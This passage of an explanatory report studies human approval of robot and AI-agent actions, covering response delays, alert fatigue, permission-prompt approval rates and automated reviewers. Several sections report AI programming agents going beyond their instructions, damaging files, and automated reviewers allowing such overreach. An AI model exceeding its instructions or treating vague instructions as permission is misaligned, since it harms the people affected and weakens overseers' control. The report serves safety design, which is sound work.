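| A short description | 55% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 13% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24% | 14% | 33 seconds |

Thirty seconds is therefore a fair estimate for a review with proper evidence. Based on these results, improving the evidence also seems a better first step than adding a second person. Two independent approvers who each saw only the short description would approve about 30% of unsafe requests (0.55 × 0.55) and refuse 16% of acceptable ones, using about 33 seconds of staff time. One approver with the best evidence makes slightly fewer errors of both kinds in the same time. Two approvers with the best evidence would approve about 6% of unsafe requests, but would use twice as much staff time.

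The percentages themselves would not apply in a hospital. Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, so the volunteers had far more reason to be suspicious than a nurse would. The difference between the two best displays was also too uncertain to show that organising the facts helped.

### Waiting for the slower approver

Suppose each approver's response time follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 seconds. Short times are then common and long ones rare, and how much longer an approver will need doesn't depend on how long they have already taken.

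If both approvers receive the request at once, the first answer takes 15 seconds on average, because either person can give it. The second takes another 30 seconds on average, for a total of 45 seconds, 1.5 times as long as with one approver. If they receive the request in sequence, the average total is 60 seconds, twice as long as with one approver.

| Arrangement | Average wait | Waits longer than 90 seconds |
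| --- | --- | --- |
| One approver | 30 seconds | 5% |
| Two approvers, asked at once | 45 seconds | 10% |
| Two approvers, asked in sequence | 60 seconds | 20% |
| Any two of three, asked at once | 25 seconds | 1% |

The two-of-three quorum is quicker than a single approver because it never waits for the slowest approver. This is also a weakness, because the slowest person may be the only one reading the request properly.

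Real response times will not be exactly exponential, but asking two similar people in sequence doubles the average wait whatever the distribution. Asking them at once takes, on average, between one and two times as long as asking one. Asking in sequence saves the second person's time when the first refuses, but the saving is small if approvers refuse only one request in 20.

These figures also assume that the approvers are free when a request arrives. If requests arrive at random and queue for one person, the average time to get an answer from that person is:

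s / (1 − ρ)

Here, s is the average review time and ρ is the share of an approver's time that reviews take up. At 24 requests an hour, reviews take up 20% of an approver's time and an answer takes 37.5 seconds. At 96 requests an hour, they take up 80% and an answer takes two and a half minutes. A hospital that wants quick answers therefore has to pay for approvers who are often idle or doing work they can drop immediately.

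Delay also keeps robots idle. If each robot sends 12 requests an hour and waits 45 seconds for each, it stands still for nine minutes of every hour. On average, three of the 20 robots would be waiting at any moment. A surgeon may be waiting too, and the scene may have changed since the first approver checked it.

Waiting for approval is most dangerous when the robot is already holding something near a person. Suppose the arm is carrying a hot tray and is halfway across the bed when the patient raises a knee, and the planner requests approval for a new path. The arm holds the tray above the patient's legs until two people answer, which takes more than 90 seconds in one case out of ten. The grip could fail in that time, or the nurse might think the arm has finished and reach for the tray.

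The hospital can avoid most such waits by having the planner request approval while the tray is still on the trolley. The approvers could also approve a retreat in advance, so the arm can go back without a new request if the way is clear.

### How approving becomes a habit

Alert fatigue means that people pay less attention to prompts after seeing many that needed no action. Suppose one robot request in 1,000 is unsafe. An approver who reviews 24 requests an hour will see an unsafe one about every 42 hours, or once in five eight-hour shifts. For all the requests in between, careful reading takes longer and doesn't change the answer. Approving also gets the robot moving and pleases the nurse waiting for it. Many unsafe requests would hurt nobody if approved, so approvers may never learn that they missed one.

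Rare targets are hard to find even without this pressure. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searched cluttered images for a particular kind of object, much as baggage screeners do. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did.

Computer users often ignore security warnings as well. Akhawe and Felt recorded more than 25 million browser warnings of several kinds for a study published in 2013. Users continued past 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only 33% of Firefox's. The two browsers have different users, but the gap suggests that a warning's design affects how often people ignore it. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, say that people click through more than 90% of insecure-connection warnings without reading them, which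 is too sweeping given these results.

Hospital software has a similar problem. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of these overrides were probably correct, because software often warns about a risk the doctor has already considered. But a doctor who correctly dismisses most alerts gets used to dismissing them, including the few that matter.

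### Approval rates for AI agents

The best current data on people approving a machine's actions come from programming agents, which ask for approval before they run a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. The two figures may cover different users and periods, so they don't prove that people became less careful.

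A high approval rate does not by itself prove rubber-stamping, because most requests may deserve approval. If one request in 100 is unsafe, an approver who catches nine out of ten unsafe requests and approves all the others will approve 99.1% of requests, compared with 100% for someone who approves everything without looking.

OpenAI's automated reviewer for its programming agent, Codex, approved a higher share of requests than Claude Code's users did, yet it was clearly checking them. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that it approved 99.1% of real requests but refused 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent went dangerously beyond its instructions.

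Anthropic also reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The same users therefore do object to some kinds of request, but this difference, too, is weak evidence of rubber-stamping, because people can reasonably disagree with a plan more often than with a routine command.

Anthropic commissioned a study to test whether people notice danger in permission prompts. Partway through a coding session, each of 1,053 paid testers saw a prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command.

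The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like fatigue, though testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Even early in a session, they missed about 83%, so fatigue doesn't explain most of the failures. The testers had nothing to lose, and some may not have understood the commands. A nurse looking at a patient would probably do better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the study to support replacing manual approval with automated review.

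Because of this decline, one fresh approver can protect the patient better than two tired ones. If a fresh approver catches 17% of dangerous requests and two tired approvers catch 5% each, the tired pair catches at most 10% together, and only if they never catch the same requests.

### What happens when two people are tired

A two-approver rule makes fatigue worse if the hospital doesn't hire more people. Suppose four staff share the 240 requests an hour. With one approver per request, each person gets 60 prompts an hour and reaches the fiftieth after 50 minutes. With two, each person gets 120 and reaches the fiftieth after 25 minutes. At 30 seconds per review, those 120 prompts take up the whole hour.

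Approvers also share responsibility, and people who share a check may do less, as some of the laboratory experiments found. Schrock warns that in a larger group nobody may feel that their decision counts. Boring requests are the most likely to be checked poorly, since each approver can assume that a colleague would notice anything odd.

People who find approvals tiresome look for ways around them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of AI agents damaging or mishandling files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt gave too little information to judge the action. Some reports had both problems.

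Similar habits are common among ordinary users. By June 2026, almost half of active Claude Code command-line users had written a rule letting certain commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run any Python program.

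Some of these users may have been supervising their agents by watching and interrupting them instead of approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Watching and interrupting can work well for software because a programmer can usually undo a mistake, but it is a poor substitute for approval when a robot arm is about to release a tray over somebody.

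At the bedside, the equivalents would be a shared badge or an "approve all" button. If a nurse gets 24 requests an hour and is away for 20 minutes, eight will be waiting when she returns, and she will be tempted to clear them together. Schrock's design prevents this by requiring a separate signature for each request, along with a PIN or fingerprint. But at five seconds per signature, 480 approvals an hour require 40 minutes of signing, which gives people another reason to leave a key plugged in or tell a colleague their PIN. Nobody appears to have measured how often robot approvers do this.

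### Sending fewer requests to people

The obvious remedy is to request approval less often. Schrock's draft limits quorums to rare actions with serious consequences, much as some hospitals reserve double checks for the most dangerous drugs. For other actions, *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a process in which software first refuses clear violations, then allows low-risk actions, and sends only what remains to a person.

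For the hospital arm, software could reject a request that exceeds the speed limit or carries a tray with the wrong code. It could let the arm move an empty gripper behind a barrier without approval, and leave the approvers to decide whether the arm should carry a tray across the bed.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that setting boundaries within which programming agents could work freely cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. The same cut would leave the hospital with about 38 requests an hour, or 38 minutes of review by pairs. Trębacz and colleagues describe a sample of 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed within such boundaries. The automated reviewer checked the other 720, refused seven, and stopped to ask the user about three.

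Requiring two approvals only for irreversible actions would probably save less work with robots near patients than with the agents Anthropic sampled. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of those agents' actions were irreversible, whereas nobody can undo a burn from a dropped tray.

Automatic refusal is the safer half of the sorting because its mistakes mostly cause delay. In Anthropic's tests, an early version of Claude Code's automated reviewer blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, it would wrongly block about one request an hour from the hospital's 20 robots. Approvers would still have to catch what the software missed, and they may be bad at it. In the study with 1,053 testers, the newer automated reviewer allowed 116 of the dangerous commands. The testers caught only six of those 116 (5%), compared with 13.6% of the dangerous commands overall.

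The earlier formula for dependence gives a value of about 0.6 for a, which is above THERP's value for high dependence. With so few commands, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. The dependence probably arose because some commands were hard for both the testers and the software to recognise. The testers never saw the software's decisions, so they were not copying it.

Automatic permission is riskier because no person sees the request. The early automatic reviewer allowed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude Code had overstepped its instructions. In most of these errors, it detected the danger but treated a vague instruction as permission. A robot's software could make the same mistake by treating "bring me the tray" as permission to carry it over the patient.

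Suppose the hospital's software wrongly allows 17% of unsafe requests, and its two approvers together miss 2.3% of the unsafe requests that reach them. About 19% of unsafe requests then get through. If the approvers would have missed only 2.3% while reviewing everything, the software has made the hospital much less safe. Assuming moderate dependence, the software helps only if reviewing everything would tire the approvers so much that each missed more than about 39% of unsafe requests. The testers in the study missed well over 39%, but nobody knows whether nurses would.

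Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves. By the same reasoning, a hospital should not let software approve the few movements that could seriously injure someone.

### Approving a task in advance

Approvers could also approve a whole task once instead of each movement. Chepuri and Srivastava describe a hospital robot that may carry one medicine package from a pharmacy desk to a particular nurses' station before 14:30. It may use the public corridor and its obstacle sensors, but may not enter private offices or deliver a different package. If the task involves ten movements, approving it once saves nine pairs of reviews.

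Such permission has to be narrow. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, part of the documentation for Codex, gives a strict example. When a user overrides a refusal, the override covers only that exact action and one retry, and the automated reviewer can refuse it again. The hospital's approvers could similarly approve one tray, one route and a window of a few minutes. They would still need to recheck the scene before the arm released anything near a person.

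Broad standing rules did worse in an experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise a simulated day in which an AI agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action. Another wrote rules in advance that told the software whether to allow, forbid or ask about four kinds of action, such as spending money.

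The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but people who wrote them blocked 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach. Automatic permission was not the main cause, because users had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group at a prompt. Most users had chosen "ask" for most kinds of action, so the rules left them with the hard decisions. The rules also saved no clear amount of time once Yan counted the time spent writing them.

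Fewer prompts don't guarantee that approvers will pay more attention to each one. A hospital should have people who understand the risks write the rules, and the rules should prompt for approval only where an approver at the bedside will know something that the rule's author could not.

The software should not set the approval rules by learning from what people approve. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and concluded that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of a stable preference. If a tired nurse approves 50 trays without looking, a system that learns from her might stop requiring approval for trays.

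Salerno and colleagues also recommend distinguishing between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach. When the nurse refuses because the patient is restless, she probably means that nothing should cross the bed for now. If the planner rules out only that path, it may send her five slightly different ones, each adding to her workload.

### Asking better questions and testing the answers

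Asking each approver a different question can shorten reviews and make it harder to approve requests out of habit. The nurse might have to say which side of the bed the drip line is on, while the operator enters the last digits of the tray's code. Both would still have to review the whole request, so that two people check for every fault. Nobody has tested whether this reduces fatigue among people who approve robot actions.

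A minimum review time is easy to enforce, but approvers can wait it out without reading. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people who read the log in time order took longer than those who saw the organised display, yet approved more unsafe requests. A 30-second minimum would also slow down review, which is already the slowest part of the system, even when a surgeon urgently needs a clamp.

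Recording review times may be more useful than enforcing them. Schrock recommends logging when each approver received, first viewed and approved a request, and treating a very fast approval as evidence of rubber-stamping. The company that runs the approval service produces these records, so the hospital should trust them no more than other data from that company.

*The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes software that stops accepting approvals from people it detects are tired. The software calculates a readiness score from 0 to 1, based on signs such as falling response times and long runs of identical decisions. If the score drops below 0.40 and there is at least one other warning sign, such as three consecutive approvals in under ten seconds each, the approver must rest, for 30 minutes by default.

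The thresholds are proposals and don't come from tests on tired people. One part of the score falls to zero after ten identical decisions, which also penalises correct work. If one request in 100 is unsafe, even a perfect approver will approve ten in a row about 90% of the time. Forced rest also creates a staffing problem. At 24 requests an hour, 12 would arrive during a 30-minute rest, and under a two-approver rule all would have to wait unless a third person could step in.

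Monitoring refusal rates has a similar weakness. At 24 requests an hour, an approver reviews 192 in an eight-hour shift. If one in 1,000 is unsafe, the shift has an 82% chance of containing none, so an approver who refuses nothing all day may have judged every request correctly. A lack of refusals would become suspicious only after about 3,000 requests, or 16 shifts. A sudden change in one person's rate is still worth asking about, particularly if the rates of colleagues reviewing the same requests haven't changed.

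Planted test requests let the hospital measure approvers' miss rates much sooner, because it knows which requests are unsafe. If one request in 50 is a test, each approver sees about four per shift and spends about 2% of their reviewing time on them. After 26 shifts, an approver will have seen about 100 tests. If they missed ten, their true miss rate is probably between 6% and 17%, which is precise enough to identify someone who has stopped checking. The tests also make unsafe requests less rare, which should help approvers notice real ones.

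The gate has to block every test request, even if both approvers allow it, so that a missed test never moves the arm. The hospital should vary the faults, because approvers who learn to recognise the usual wrong label may catch every test and still miss a drip line. It should also compare results from the start and end of a shift. If approvers catch far fewer tests after several hours, shorter turns at approving would probably help more than another on-screen warning.
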